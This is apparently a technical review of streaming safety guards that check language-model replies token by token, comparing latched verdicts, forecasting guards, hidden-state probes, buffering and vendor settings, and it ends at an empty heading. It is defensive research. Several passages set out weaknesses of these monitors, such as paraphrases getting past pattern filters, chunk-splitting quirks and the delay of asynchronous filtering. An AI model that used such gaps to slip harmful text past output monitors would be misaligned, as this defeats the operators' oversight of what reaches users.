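Under a latched verdict, even very rare errors add up over a reply. If each token of a harmless reply has an independent chance *q* of triggering a false stop, the chance of at least one in *n* tokens is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

For *q* = 0.01% and *n* = 500, the latched guard's chance of a false stop is 4.9%, or about one reply in 20. A guard with the same error rate that judged only the finished reply would be wrong once in 10,000 replies. At 2,000 tokens, the latched guard's chance of a false stop rises to 18%. To keep false stops below 1% at 500 tokens, it would have to make no more than about one error in 50,000 tokens.

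If false flags were independent, two in a row would occur in only about one 500-token reply in 200,000, so debouncing would almost eliminate false stops. But a garden-path misreading usually lasts for several words, until a later word corrects it. Lenin and colleagues found that their guard sometimes fired on innocent phrases such as "kill the lights". If "kill" raises the score, it may well stay high at "the" and fall only at "lights", after two flags in a row have already ended the reply. If every false flag had an even chance of being followed by another, debouncing would prevent only half of the false stops.

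If the verdict is latched, the lower score at "lights" comes too late, and a temporary misreading stops the reply for good. *Kelp* goes further and trains the guard with a penalty whenever its harm score falls from one token to the next. This steadies the scores on replies that turn harmful, but it also discourages the guard from lowering its score when later words correct a misreading. *Kelp* notes that one false positive is enough to halt a whole reply.

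Lenin and colleagues let the application decide what to do after a latched verdict. The application could let the reply finish and send it for review. This would preserve any later words that correct an early misreading, but if the reply was harmful, the user would read all of it.

Operators can avoid assuming independence by measuring false alarms over whole replies. De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, study monitors that check whether a model is getting stuck in a repetitive loop. They run the monitor on healthy replies and choose the lowest threshold at which no more than a set share of those replies, such as 5%, ever triggers an alarm. This counts several false flags in one reply as a single error, as a user would experience them. The threshold depends on the sample, though, and one set on short, everyday replies would be too low for long or sensitive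 ones.

The rate of false stops depends heavily on the subject. The Sing Team had models answer ordinary questions, mostly about mathematics, programming and general knowledge. Versions of Qwen3Guard-Stream flagged between 0.05% and 0.07% of the replies on average, far below the 4.9% in the calculation. HaloGuard 2.0 flagged 14.3% of the safe replies in its benchmarks, which deliberately include sensitive subjects, and 27% in one benchmark. The guards differ, but the difference in subjects probably explains most of the gap. Users who ask about overdoses or explosives for legitimate reasons encounter most of the false stops.

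### Accuracy against full-response guards

On whole replies, streaming guards score close to guards that wait for the end. The table gives F1 scores out of 100. The Streaming Content Monitor's scores are macro F1, so they can't be compared with the others.

| Streaming guard | Its score | Full-response guard | Its score | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Streaming Content Monitor, 1.5B | 97.9 | Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 98.2 | FineHarm |
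| Streaming Content Monitor, 7B | 97.5 | Qwen2.5, 7B | 92.8 | FineHarm |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, 4B | 81.8 | Qwen3Guard-Gen, 4B | 83.7 | 7 English benchmarks |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, 8B | 81.1 | Qwen3Guard-Gen, 8B | 83.9 | 7 English benchmarks |
| HaloGuard 2.0, 0.8B | 83.6 | Qwen3Guard-Gen, 4B and 8B | 83.6 | 6 English benchmarks |

The Streaming Content Monitor has the highest scores, but it was also tested on the easiest data. Li and colleagues evaluated it on a held-out tenth of FineHarm, which had been through the same filter as the training data and so contains few safe replies with a suspicious sentence. The monitor's large lead over the full-response guard at 7 billion parameters is due more to the guard's weak result than to the monitor's performance, since the guard did worse at that size than at 1.5 billion parameters.

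The 7-billion-parameter full-response guard scored only 78.6 and wrongly flagged 37% of safe replies when it was run on unfinished text without retraining. An operator therefore can't turn a full-response guard into a good streaming guard just by running it more often.

The Qwen3Guard comparison is the best controlled of the three, because the two versions share their developers, base models and safety policy. The streaming version scores two or three points lower than the other. Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to partial context and the need for speed, and warn that the streaming guard may be less reliable on ambiguous phrases early in a reply. The Sing Team tested the 8-billion-parameter versions on eight benchmarks and found a gap of 1.2 points under the stricter setting.

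HaloGuard 2.0 appears to close the gap using a much smaller model, scoring 83.63 against 83.57. However, Lenin and colleagues chose its two thresholds on the same benchmarks they report. When they chose the thresholds on one half of each benchmark and tested on the other, the score was 83.3. This check does not rule out an advantage from the training data, which they designed partly around the guard's mistakes on those six benchmarks. They excluded the test replies, but still gave the guard extra training on the kinds of reply it had got wrong.

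The equal averages also hide large differences on individual benchmarks. HaloGuard beats both Qwen3Guard-Gen models by at least nine points on two of the benchmarks and trails them on the other four. On WildGuardTest, which includes many adversarial prompts, HaloGuard misses 30% of the harmful replies.

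## Stopping when harmful text is likely to follow

A forecasting guard estimates at every word how likely the text so far is to become a harmful reply, and the software stops the reply once the estimate is high enough, even if nothing harmful has appeared yet. A guard trained on HaloGuard's labels, by contrast, has to guess only during the first word or two of a harmful passage.

Kavumba and colleagues use the prefix "To build a bomb, first you must" to argue for forecasting whether harmful text is likely to follow. A boundary detector may rate the prefix safe because it contains no instructions. But if most of the likely endings are instructions, a guard that waits for the first instruction lets the user read it. Forecasting also removes the need for exact boundary labels, which are expensive to make and specific to one way of splitting text into tokens.

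### Sixteen ways to continue

Kavumba and colleagues call their guard StreamGuard. It estimates the value of a prefix, which they define as the expected harmfulness of the finished reply:

V(*x*, *y*) = average of O(*x*, *y* + *c*) over the likely continuations *c*

Here *x* is the user's prompt, *y* is the prefix, and O is a judge that scores a finished reply from 0 (safe) to 1 (harmful).

The researchers could not average over every possible continuation, so they sampled 16 for each prefix. Four models (a small and a large version each of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5) wrote four continuations apiece. A full-response guard scored the finished replies, and the mean score became the training target for that prefix.

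Suppose the prefix is the ambiguous "To synthesise this compound, you would first need", and five of the 16 continuations are refusals, seven are textbook overviews and four are complete procedures for making something dangerous. If the judge gives each procedure a 1 and everything else a 0, the target is 4/16, or 0.25. A boundary label would be "safe", because the prefix contains no procedure yet. The target stays at 0.25 even if the reply in the training data went on to give the procedure. StreamGuard trains on the label of the actual reply only at the last token.

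A target estimated from 16 samples is imprecise. If a quarter of all possible continuations were harmful, nearly 40% of sets of 16 would contain at most two harmful continuations or at least six. But the guard trains on a great many prefixes, so overestimates and underestimates partly cancel out.

The sampling also takes a lot of compute. Labeling every prefix of a 300-token reply requires 4,800 finished replies. The researchers found that a guard did about as well when trained on labels at only the first token and every eighth token after that, which cuts the number to roughly 600.

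### StreamGuard against a boundary detector

The main test uses 813 harmful replies in which annotators marked the sentence where the harm begins. A stop is on time if the guard fires by the end of that sentence. To measure false positives, Kavumba and colleagues used the safe replies in XSTest, which share many words with dangerous requests. The table compares StreamGuard with Qwen3Guard-Stream, the boundary detector, in the strict setting that treats borderline content as unsafe.

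| Guard | On time | Late | Missed | False positives on XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StreamGuard, 8B | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, 8B | 89.9% | 2.2% | 7.9% | 4.6% |
| StreamGuard, 3B | 92.4% | 2.8% | 4.8% | 6.0% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, 4B | 91.0% | 2.7% | 6.3% | 4.9% |

At 8 billion parameters, StreamGuard stops about 22 more of the 813 replies on time than the boundary detector and misses about 24 fewer. Their false-positive rates differ by 0.1 points, which is less than the variation between training runs. The case for forecasting is weaker among the smaller models, where StreamGuard still catches more harm but wrongly flags 6.0% of the safe replies, compared with 4.9% for the boundary detector. The smaller StreamGuard has a billion fewer parameters than the smaller boundary detector, which may explain some of the extra false positives.

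A stop at the first word also counts as on time, so the test gives credit for early stops even if the guard had no reason to make them. The two guards also differ in their base models and training data, so we can't tell from the results how much of the lead is due to forecasting.

Kavumba and colleagues' own variations are better controlled, because they keep the base model fixed and change only how the 16 scores are converted into a training target. If the target is the highest score instead of the mean, the synthesis prefix gets a 1, because at least one continuation is harmful. A guard trained this way stops 95.1% of harmful replies on time, but its false-positive rate rises to 6.8%. If the target is the lowest score, the prefix gets a 0. That guard stops only 82.5% of harmful replies on time and wrongly flags 4.1% of safe ones. Giving more weight to the most harmful continuations in training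 therefore reduces the harmful text users read but makes the guard cut off more safe replies.

### Giving every prefix the label of the ending

A simpler way to train a forecaster needs no sampled continuations. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes guards that Anthropic trained on examples generated from written rules about permitted and forbidden content. The output classifier gives a score after every token, and training pushes each score toward the label of the full reply. If the reply ends in a recipe for a chemical weapon, the target is 1 at every token, including the first.

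Kavumba and colleagues object that this marks innocent openings such as "The" as unsafe whenever they occur in a harmful reply. The objection leaves out the safe replies that start the same way. Suppose that a share *h* of the training replies with a given opening are harmful, and the guard gives that opening the score *p*. The training minimises a quantity called cross-entropy, which for this opening averages

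−*h* log *p* − (1 − *h*) log(1 − *p*)

Setting the derivative to zero gives *p* = *h*. If 25 harmful replies and 75 safe ones begin with "To synthesise this compound, you would first need", the best score is 0.25, which is also StreamGuard's target when four of 16 continuations are harmful. Each training reply acts as one sampled continuation. So many safe replies begin with "The" that its score should stay low.

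The objection still applies when the training data lacks safe replies. If every training reply that starts with the synthesis prefix goes on to give the procedure, the guard learns to score that prefix near 1. Long prefixes rarely occur twice in a dataset, so the guard usually has to generalise from replies with similar openings, and it does that badly if nearly all of them are harmful. StreamGuard's 16 continuations supply some of the missing safe replies.

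The share *h* also depends on the training data, which usually has a far higher proportion of harmful replies than real traffic. If developers train on equal numbers of safe and harmful replies, an opening equally common in both gets a score of 0.5, even if only one in a thousand real replies with that opening is harmful. The operator has to correct for this when choosing the threshold.

### Training for a stop that nobody can take back

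Once a guard with a latched verdict stops a reply, a later fall in the score can't restore it, so a probability of harm isn't quite the right score for such a guard. Sharma and colleagues therefore also trained with the cumulative maximum, which replaces each token's score with the highest score up to that point.

Suppose that equal numbers of safe and harmful replies begin with the same *n* tokens. The guard has to give this opening the same score, *a*, in both. The next *m* tokens make it obvious which kind of reply it is, so the guard scores them close to 1 in the harmful replies and close to 0 in the safe ones.

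Under the original method, *a* affects only the *n* opening tokens. The harmful replies pull *a* toward 1 and the safe replies pull it equally toward 0, so the best value is 0.5.

With the cumulative maximum, a high early score also counts against the guard at every later token of a safe reply, because it remains the maximum until the end. In a harmful reply it makes no difference after the opening, since the later scores are higher anyway. For one reply of each kind, the total is

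−*n* log *a* − (*n* + *m*) log(1 − *a*)

which is lowest at *a* = *n* / (2*n* + *m*).

| Ambiguous tokens (*n*) | Decisive tokens (*m*) | Best score for the opening |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 90 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 490 | 0.02 |

In every row, half of the replies are harmful, so a score of 0.09 is no longer the probability of harm. The training now discourages the guard from stopping a reply until the text is decisive, and more strongly when more of the reply remains. This is partly reasonable because an early false stop discards more text in a long reply. But length is a crude measure of what the user loses, since a short reply such as "No, never skip your insulin" is worth more than many long essays.

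Sharma and colleagues report that the cumulative maximum improved performance but could make training unstable, because only the highest-scoring token receives a correction. They started with the ordinary scores and shifted gradually to the maximum over the first three-quarters of training.

### Giving the most alarming tokens more weight

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) return to the same problem in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They point out that when the same harmless opening appears in one harmful reply and one safe reply, ordinary cross-entropy pushes the opening's score to 0.5. They address this by weighting some tokens more than others.

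The guard here is a probe, a very small classifier that takes in numbers from inside the model writing the reply. For each token it computes a logit, a raw value that is then converted to a score between 0 and 1. A logit of 0 corresponds to a score of 0.5, −3 to 0.05 and 3 to 0.95. Training weights each token in proportion to *e* raised to its logit, so tokens that the probe already scores as harmful count the most.

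In a harmful reply with ten opening tokens at −3 and ninety harmful tokens at 3, the opening receives only 0.03% of the total weight, so the label "harmful" barely affects its score. In a safe reply with the same opening at −3 and ninety later tokens at −5, the opening has the highest scores and receives 45% of the weight. The probe therefore learns how to score the opening mostly from the safe reply, and the opening's score moves close to 0.

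For the same opening, the three methods lead to scores of 0.5, 0.09 and almost 0. All three start from labels on whole replies, but only the first produces a forecast. The third trains the probe to recognise harm once it has appeared, without anyone marking where it appears.

Cunningham and colleagues also average the logits of 16 neighbouring tokens during training. If one token spikes to 8 among fifteen at −3, the average is about −2.3, a score of 0.09, so a single odd word like this can't trigger a stop. Averaging also delays the detection of real harm. If the logits jump from −3 to 3 when the harm begins and stay there, the average needs eight tokens to reach 0. In their tests, which held the refusal rate on ordinary chats constant, attacks succeeded most often against a probe with neither change and least often against a probe with both.

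The *SingProbe Technical Report* notes that at the start of training, when the logits are close to arbitrary, this method can give great weight to tokens that score high by accident. The Sing Team's probe starts with equal weights and phases in the unequal ones as its scores spread apart.

The team then trained four probes on the same data and base model, changing only the training method. One follows *Kelp*, in which Li and colleagues label the first ten tokens of every reply safe and give the last ten the label of the whole reply. The figures are AUCs averaged over three benchmarks. An AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one.

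| Training method | Telling harmful replies from safe ones | Telling harmful tokens from safe ones |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weight for every token | 0.974 | 0.923 |
| Weights by Cunningham and colleagues | 0.988 | 0.948 |
| Method from *Kelp* | 0.991 | 0.919 |
| The Sing Team's phased-in weights | 0.989 | 0.948 |

Unequal weights clearly help a probe find the harmful part of a reply, but phasing them in gives almost no further improvement on this measure. Although the *Kelp* method is the best at judging replies, it is the worst at locating the harm in them, possibly because its labels mark the first ten tokens safe even when a reply is harmful from the first word.

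But the right-hand column measures detection. A perfect forecaster would do badly on this measure because it would give high scores to safe tokens that come just before harmful ones.

### What the model's internal states add

As a language model processes a token, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers called a hidden state. The model uses these to work out the probabilities for the next token, so they are an obvious place to look for signs of what it will write. *PGuard* (2026), a guard from Alibaba, computes a risk score for the text so far from the hidden states after a token, while the model uses the same states to predict the next one.

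Hidden states can add information about the model but not about the text, because the model computes them from the prompt and the prefix. Suppose one model usually refuses after "To synthesise this compound, you would first need", and another usually complies. A guard that reads only the text must give both the same score. A probe could give the second a higher score if its hidden states differ in a way that correlates with complying. Neither guard can predict which token the sampler will pick when several are likely.

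In *ForeSight*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested how early such signs appear. They had two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, answer risky prompts from five benchmarks, and kept only the replies that three judge models labeled the same way. Their classifier predicted whether the finished reply would be harmful from the hidden states after the first token. Its F1 averaged 73 for Llama and 77 for Qwen. Qwen3Guard, which received the prompt and the first ten tokens as text, averaged 62 and 55.

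This comparison gives the hidden-state classifier an advantage. Wang and colleagues trained it to forecast these two models' replies, whereas Qwen3Guard had only learned to judge text and received no further training. They also trained one text classifier, RoBERTa, on the same forecasting task. It averaged only 45 and 48, but it is a much older and smaller language model. A modern text guard trained to forecast, such as StreamGuard, would have been a stronger baseline.

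Some of the test sets also contain very few harmful replies. On one benchmark with Qwen3-8B, the published scores match what a set of 94 replies, only one of them harmful, would produce. If the set was like that, both *ForeSight* and the next-best method caught the harmful reply, and *ForeSight*'s lead of 26.5 points comes from raising one false alarm where the other method raised nine. When Wang and colleagues trained the classifier on one benchmark and tested it on the other four, its average F1 fell to between 42 and 59 for Llama and between 59 and 72 for Qwen.

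They also shifted the hidden states away from the direction that the classifier associated with harm, then let the model continue. This lowered the share of harmful replies from 79% to 70%, while a shift in a random direction lowered it to 74%. The direction therefore seems to have some influence on what the model writes, but about half of the effect could come from disturbing the hidden states in any direction.

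The Sing Team's experiment is closer to what a streaming guard does. They collected 500 prompts, each with the beginning of a reply that annotators had labelled safe, and recorded the probe's score at the last token. The model then wrote eight continuations of each prefix, and a separate guard judged them. Overall, 12% of the continuations were harmful, but the share was about 2% for the prefixes with the lowest scores and 43% for those with the highest.

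Since all the prefixes were safe, the probe can't have been reacting to harmful text in them, but it may have been reacting to the user's question. A dangerous question makes a harmful ending more likely and could also raise the score, and a text guard can read the question without access to hidden states. The team did not run a text guard on the same prefixes, so the experiment shows that the scores predict harm but not that hidden states are needed to predict it.

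Other results support a more modest claim, that hidden states contain much of what text guards detect and something that they miss. *Stop Early, Spend Less* (2026) reports that a probe on a single middle layer reproduces most of a strong guard's decisions. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe's scores agreed less with those of a text classifier than two text classifiers agreed with each other, and that averaging probe and text-classifier scores worked better than using either alone. These results do not show that the additional information in hidden states is about text the model has yet to generate.

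*Kelp* includes an explicit step for anticipating risk. The guard keeps a running memory of the reply, and after each token it pushes the memory further in the direction it just moved. At run time the push is 1/2048 of the latest change, so it can hardly affect the score, and *Kelp* mostly detects harm using its memory of the reply so far.

Two of *PGuard*'s three versions have a similar memory. Its developers labelled segments of text and trained the guard on positions near the end of each segment, where the meaning is clearer than at the first word. The operator can set a separate threshold for each kind of harm and have the guard report a score only every few tokens. In those two versions, the skipped tokens still update the memory.

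Probes are popular mainly because they need little extra computation. The model has already computed the hidden states, and the Sing Team measured an added delay of less than 0.5% per token.

### Predicting the ending in words

*FreoStream* uses forecasts for the opposite purpose, to let suspicious replies continue. Its example is a streaming guard that stops at "overdose" in a reply about preventing overdoses. The system works in four steps:

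1. An ordinary streaming guard scores each token.
2. When it flags one, a second version of the guard writes a short summary of how the reply will probably continue.
3. The second guard reasons about the prefix together with the predicted ending, and gives its own verdict.
4. The software stops the reply only if both verdicts are "unsafe".

To train the second guard, the researchers cut replies off at random points and had GPT-4o write the summary and the reasoning. Another model compared each summary with the real ending, and the researchers discarded poor matches. This probably removed many of the prefixes that could have led to either a harmful or a harmless ending, which are the most important ones to train a guard on.

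With GPT-4o writing the replies, the second guard reduced the average rate of wrongful refusals from 28.7% to 7.2% on four collections of sensitive but harmless requests. The share of attacks that succeeded rose only from 12.0% to 12.5%. With DeepSeek-R1 writing the replies, wrongful refusals fell from 20.9% to 9.4%.

These are large improvements, but for the comparison the researchers removed the prediction, the reasoning and the second verdict together. A second verdict that didn't involve predicting the rest of the reply might have achieved much of the same. Confirmation can also be slow, because the second guard can write up to 1,024 tokens before it reaches a verdict. The reply keeps streaming during that time, so a longer delay exposes the user to more of it.

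*FreoStream* cannot separate the two insulin replies at "well" either, because they are still identical there. It lets both continue if it predicts the correction and stops both if it predicts more bad advice.

### Stopped for text that never came

The main objection to forecasting is that it can stop a reply because of words the reply might never have contained. Lenin and colleagues' list of errors specific to streaming includes stopping a reply that would have stayed safe and stopping one after the user has already read the harmful text. Forecasting reduces late stops but may cause more unnecessary ones.

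A threshold reduces the number of safe replies that a guard stops, because prefixes with mostly harmless continuations get low scores. But even if the scores are accurate, one in ten replies stopped at a score of 0.9 would have been safe. In the Sing Team's experiment, stopping every prefix in the highest-scoring group would have cut off 57 safe continuations for every 43 harmful ones.

Whether that is worthwhile depends on what happens if the guard waits. Let *v* be the probability that the reply turns harmful, *c* the cost of losing a safe reply, and *e* the cost of what the user reads before the guard catches a harmful one. Stopping now is better if

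*v* × *e* > (1 − *v*) × *c*

For the synthesis prefix, *v* is 0.25, so stopping is justified only if the exposure is more than three times as bad as a lost reply. The harm from exposure, *e*, is small for a long procedure that the guard can stop partway, which favours waiting. It is large for the insulin advice, so an early stop is much easier to justify.

Mistaken forecasts are also harder to review than a boundary detector's mistakes, because the operator's log may contain only a fragment that breaks no rule, such as "To synthesise this compound, you would first need".

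A forecast also depends on whose continuations the developers sample. Suppose the four harmful continuations of the synthesis prefix came from these models:

| Model | Harmful continuations | Target if this were the only model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8B | 3 of 4 | 0.75 |
| Llama 3, 70B | 1 of 4 | 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 0 of 4 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5, 72B | 0 of 4 | 0 |

Given the same prefix and a threshold of 0.5, a guard trained on the first model's continuations would stop the reply, while a guard trained on any other model's continuations would let it continue.

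Kavumba and colleagues' results show an effect of this kind. When only the small Llama model wrote the continuations, StreamGuard stopped 93.8% of harmful replies on time. When only the small Qwen model wrote them, it stopped 85.9%, below the boundary detector's 89.9%, and missed almost as many harmful replies as the detector did. StreamGuard's lead in the main comparison therefore depends on the choice of models. Kavumba and colleagues recommend a mixture, which gave better overall accuracy than either model alone, but a mixture of four models can still behave differently from the model that the operator runs. If the operator's model refuses more reliably than those four, the guard will stop some of its replies because other models would have continued them with harmful text.

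Developers can avoid this by training the guard on replies from the model it will monitor, as Wang and colleagues did, and Li and colleagues did for *Kelp*. But they then need new replies, labels and a newly trained guard for every new model.

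## Holding text back until a verdict is safer

Software can hold a short stretch of the model's output in a buffer and show it to the user only after the guard has checked it. The guard can then read the next few words instead of predicting them. StreamGuard was trained on continuations from a mixture of models, whereas a buffer contains the actual output of the operator's own model.

The two insulin replies are identical up to "well". If the guard waits a few more words, until the end of the sentence, it has two different texts to judge, because the harmful sentence ends at "well" and the safe one continues with "some videos say".

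If the classifier flags the harmful sentence, the software can still delete that sentence from the buffer. The user has read only the harmless first sentence, "Many people ask this." At five words a second, that sentence appears after 0.8 seconds. If the whole reply stayed hidden until a full-response guard had finished, the user would wait four seconds to see it.

The drawback is that text arrives in bursts. In the safe reply, the user waits 2.2 seconds for the second sentence, then gets all eleven words at once. An application can smooth this out by revealing each released sentence word by word, and a faster model shortens the pauses. Once the model writes faster than the user reads, checked text builds up ahead of the reader, and the only noticeable wait is for the first sentence.

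### One sentence behind the model

*SentGuard* keeps generation, moderation and display one sentence apart. While the model writes the third sentence, the guard classifies the prompt together with the first two, and the user reads the first. The guard rechecks the whole prefix each time, so it can detect when a harmless-looking sentence completes something harmful.

Because the model keeps writing during each check, the checks add little time. The researchers estimated the delay by replaying replies that averaged 160 tokens in 16 chunks, with a guard that needs 36 milliseconds per check. If the model paused for every check, the reply would finish 576 milliseconds late. When the model keeps writing, only the last check adds time, so the delay is 36 milliseconds at speeds from 20 to 160 tokens a second. At 320 tokens a second, the model writes a chunk faster than the guard can check one, and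 the delay grows to about 100 milliseconds. These figures leave out the wait for the first chunk, which takes half a second to write at 20 tokens a second.

Across five benchmarks, the guard flagged an average of 90.5% of harmful replies within their first two sentences. It also flagged 7.41% of safe replies at some point. The researchers built one of the benchmarks from the same kind of data they used for training. The table gives averages over the other four.

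| Guard | Harmful replies flagged within two sentences | Safe replies flagged at any point |
|---|---|---|
| *SentGuard*, 4B | 90.7% | 8.1% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, 8B | 77.8% | 8.5% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen, 8B, on partial replies | 84.3% | 11.8% |

Most of the lead over Qwen3Guard-Stream comes from one benchmark, WildGuardTest, where the leading guard flagged 88.7% of harmful replies within two sentences and Qwen3Guard-Stream flagged 52.8%. As in the StreamGuard test, a flag raised before any harm appears still counts as an early detection.

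The sentence guard and the token guard flagged almost the same share of safe replies, even though the sentence guard runs fewer checks and so has fewer chances to make a mistake. Qwen3Guard-Stream already ignores isolated flags, so the remaining false alarms on these benchmarks probably come more from sensitive subjects than from stray scores.

A buffer also doesn't make an ordinary guard good at judging unfinished text. When the researchers trained their guard only on complete replies, it flagged 61.3% of WildGuardTest's harmful replies within two sentences. Adding partial replies to the training data raised this to 88.7%.

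Even a well-trained guard protects the user only if it flags the first harmful sentence. If it flags only the next one, the user has already read the first.

Where the software cuts the text also matters. *SentGuard* cuts at punctuation, and ten tokens is short for a sentence, so many of its chunks are probably headings, list items or clauses. If a comma ended a chunk, the guard would have to judge the safe insulin reply at "well," and the extra words would again come too late. Even a full sentence can be too short, because a correction may not come until the next one.

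### Withholding the piece that completes a pattern

Some rules are simple enough for exact matching, with no learned guard. Frost (2026), in *Withholding the Completing Chunk*, describes a system in which the operator lists forbidden pairs of text patterns. A pair is complete once both patterns have appeared somewhere in the reply. The software then follows four steps:

1. Take the next chunk from the model.
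2. Add it to the text so far and check every pair.
3. If a pair is complete, withhold the chunk and end the reply.
4. Otherwise, release the chunk.

The software has to check each chunk before releasing it. Otherwise, the user would already have the completed pattern by the time the check found a match.

Frost illustrates the rule with a harmless pair, the whole words "color" and "shape":

| New chunk | Text so far | "color" found? | "shape" found? | Action |
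|---|---|---|---|---|
| color | color | yes, for now | no | release |
| s | colors | no | no | release |
| color | colors color | yes | no | release |
| shape | colors color shape | yes | yes, for now | withhold |

The first match is a small garden path, because "color" counts as a whole word until the "s" arrives and turns it into "colors". If the software had recorded the match permanently at the first chunk, it would have kept the mistake for the rest of the reply. Frost's program therefore keeps matches that later text can undo separate from final ones.

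The match at the fourth chunk is just as uncertain, because the next letter could be another "s". The software withholds the chunk anyway, because Frost's rule depends only on the text so far.

Rescanning the whole reply after every chunk would be slow when a long reply arrives in small pieces, so the program records how far each pattern has matched. Frost proves that this shortcut gives the same decisions as a full rescan, up to and including the first block. The proof covers every policy written in a restricted pattern language and every way of splitting the text into chunks. If the two methods agree before a chunk, they find the same patterns after it, so they complete the same pairs and make the same decision. Tests on about 202,000 cases in two programming languages found no disagreement.

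The theorem does not show that the patterns identify harmful text. A paraphrase would get past them, and Frost presents the system as a narrow backstop for use alongside learned guards. The user has also already received everything before the withheld chunk.

The theorem still allows the decision to depend on how the text is divided into chunks, although Frost writes that the division becomes irrelevant. The software releases "shapes" if it arrives as one chunk, but if "shape" arrives first and "s" follows, the software withholds "shape" and ends the reply. Both methods in the proof make this mistake, so they still agree with each other.

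Waiting for one more character would fix it, because the next character always shows whether a word has ended. No fixed wait is enough for a guard that judges meaning, because the words that change its verdict could come a clause or a paragraph later.

### A second check for flagged text

A slow, accurate guard takes too much computing time to run on every token of every reply. Two-stage checking runs a faster guard on everything and sends only the text it flags to the slower one. The faster guard can then have a low threshold, because a false alarm uses some extra computing time instead of blocking a reply.

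A safe reply ends early only if both guards get it wrong:

share of safe replies stopped = share that the first guard flags × share of those that the second confirms

The same pattern applies to harmful replies. If the first guard flags 95% of them and the second confirms 97% of those, the pair catches 92%. The second guard cannot catch a harmful reply that the first one missed.

*PGuard* reports that its probe flagged 0.215% of a collection of everyday replies, and that a second guard, which reasons about the text, reduced this to 0.056%, or 16 replies. The second guard also improved the overall score on replies to prompts designed to draw out harmful content, but only by removing false alarms.

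Anthropic uses the same arrangement on a larger scale. Cunningham and colleagues first put a small classifier in front of one that used about three times as much compute. The small classifier passed only about 10% of traffic to the second, but it still accounted for 77% of the compute because it ran on all traffic. They then replaced it with a probe, which uses almost no compute, and tested the new system on live traffic for a month. The probe passed on about 5.5% of traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05%, so fewer than one in a hundred of the passed-on exchanges were flagged.

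In this system, the final logit is 55% of the probe's logit plus 45% of the second classifier's. If the probe's logit is 3 and the classifier's is −5, the final logit is −0.6, which gives a score of 0.35. A strongly positive logit from the probe could therefore still outweigh a mildly negative one from the classifier.

Two-stage checking also reduces the delay caused by holding text back. An operator could pause the display whenever the first guard flags a reply, whereas *FreoStream* keeps streaming while the second guard runs. If the second check took two seconds and 5.5% of replies needed it, the average added wait would be 0.11 seconds, and most users would notice no delay. The operator would still need a small buffer, because the first guard must flag the text before it reaches the screen.

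### Taking a verdict back

Spoken dialogue systems also have to act on unfinished sentences, and researchers design them to revise their earlier output. In their 2009 model of incremental dialogue processing, David Schlangen and Gabriel Skantze divide each component's output into small units. A component can add a unit, revoke it if later input proves it wrong, or commit to it, after which it may not change. If a speech recogniser outputs "four" and the speaker turns out to be saying "forty", it revokes the first word and adds the second. Links between units show what other components built on "four", so that those components can undo that work.

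Revising the whole analysis at every word takes a lot of computing, and most words don't require it. Patrick Kahardipraja, Brielen Madureira and Schlangen therefore trained a system called TAPIR (2023) to decide at each word whether to extend its existing output or revise it.

A guard could treat a flag as a unit of this kind. When it flags the text, the software stops releasing words but lets the model keep writing where the user can't see it. If the score falls again within a set number of words, the software releases the held text. Otherwise, it deletes that text. In the safe insulin reply, the guard might raise a flag at "well" and withdraw it at "They are wrong", six words later. The user would wait another 1.2 seconds and then get the correct advice. Milward and Cooper's parser, by contrast, never lifts a block.

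The guard would have to judge the whole text again before withdrawing the flag, because a reply that ends with a reassuring sentence can still contain a working recipe.

Guards with a memory may also be slow to withdraw a flag. On one benchmark, *PGuard* measured how many flagged replies kept a score above 0.5 for at least 50 tokens in a row. About 93% did in versions that keep a running average of earlier text, compared with 60% to 69% in versions without memory. *PGuard* presents this persistence as an advantage, which it is for harmful replies. But the test did not separate correct flags from wrong ones, and a guard that keeps every flag will also keep those caused by a misreading.

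All of this works only while the text is in the buffer. A speech recogniser can signal another component to discard "four", but software can't make a user forget "Stop taking your insulin once you feel well". The application can remove the sentence and show a correction, but by then the user may have acted on it or closed the page. The software therefore can't usefully take back a verdict of "safe" once the user has read the text, although it can take back a verdict of "harmful" as long as the model keeps writing.

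### What the vendors' settings do

Microsoft and Amazon let developers choose when to release text. Microsoft's *Content streaming* describes two modes for Azure OpenAI, its service for running OpenAI's models. In the default mode, the service collects text in a buffer, filters it and returns it in chunks. If a chunk breaks the policy, the developer gets an error instead.

In the asynchronous mode, the service sends each token immediately and runs the filter in the background. Microsoft guarantees a signal within about 1,000 characters of the offending text. The harmful insulin reply is only 110 characters long, so the user could read all of it before the signal arrived. Microsoft recommends that applications using this mode redact text they have already shown. Microsoft (2023) initially required customers to apply for approval to use the feature, but any customer can now switch it on.

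The asynchronous mode also returns "check_offset", the position up to which the filter has checked the text. It never moves backwards, so it resembles the commitments in Schlangen and Skantze's model. A developer could use it to grey out unchecked text or to hold that text back, which would recreate the default mode with a different chunk size.

Amazon's Bedrock service offers a similar choice. Its default mode scans each chunk before release, while its asynchronous mode sends chunks immediately and blocks only chunks that come after a detection. AWS warns that the asynchronous mode can't mask sensitive information, presumably because masking a phone number means replacing it before anyone sees it.

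AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026) lists a default interval of 50 characters between checks for Bedrock's agents. In both insulin replies, the fiftieth character falls inside the word "once", so the guard would first check the text after roughly "Many people ask this. Stop taking your insulin once", before the advice is clear in either reply. A longer interval would give the guard more context, but the text would arrive in larger pieces.

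OpenAI's guard toolkit waits for every check to finish by default, and labels its streaming option "Fast but Less Safe".

Anthropic's *Streaming refusals* says that when the API stops a reply partway through, it adds no refusal message, so the application has to explain what happened. Anthropic's more recent documentation shows a response that also includes a category of harm and a one-sentence explanation, which the application could pass on.

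The developer must then remove or rewrite the refused turn before continuing the conversation. Anthropic warns that the refusals will otherwise continue, so a wrong stop can make the user lose more than one reply.

### When a stop is worth its cost

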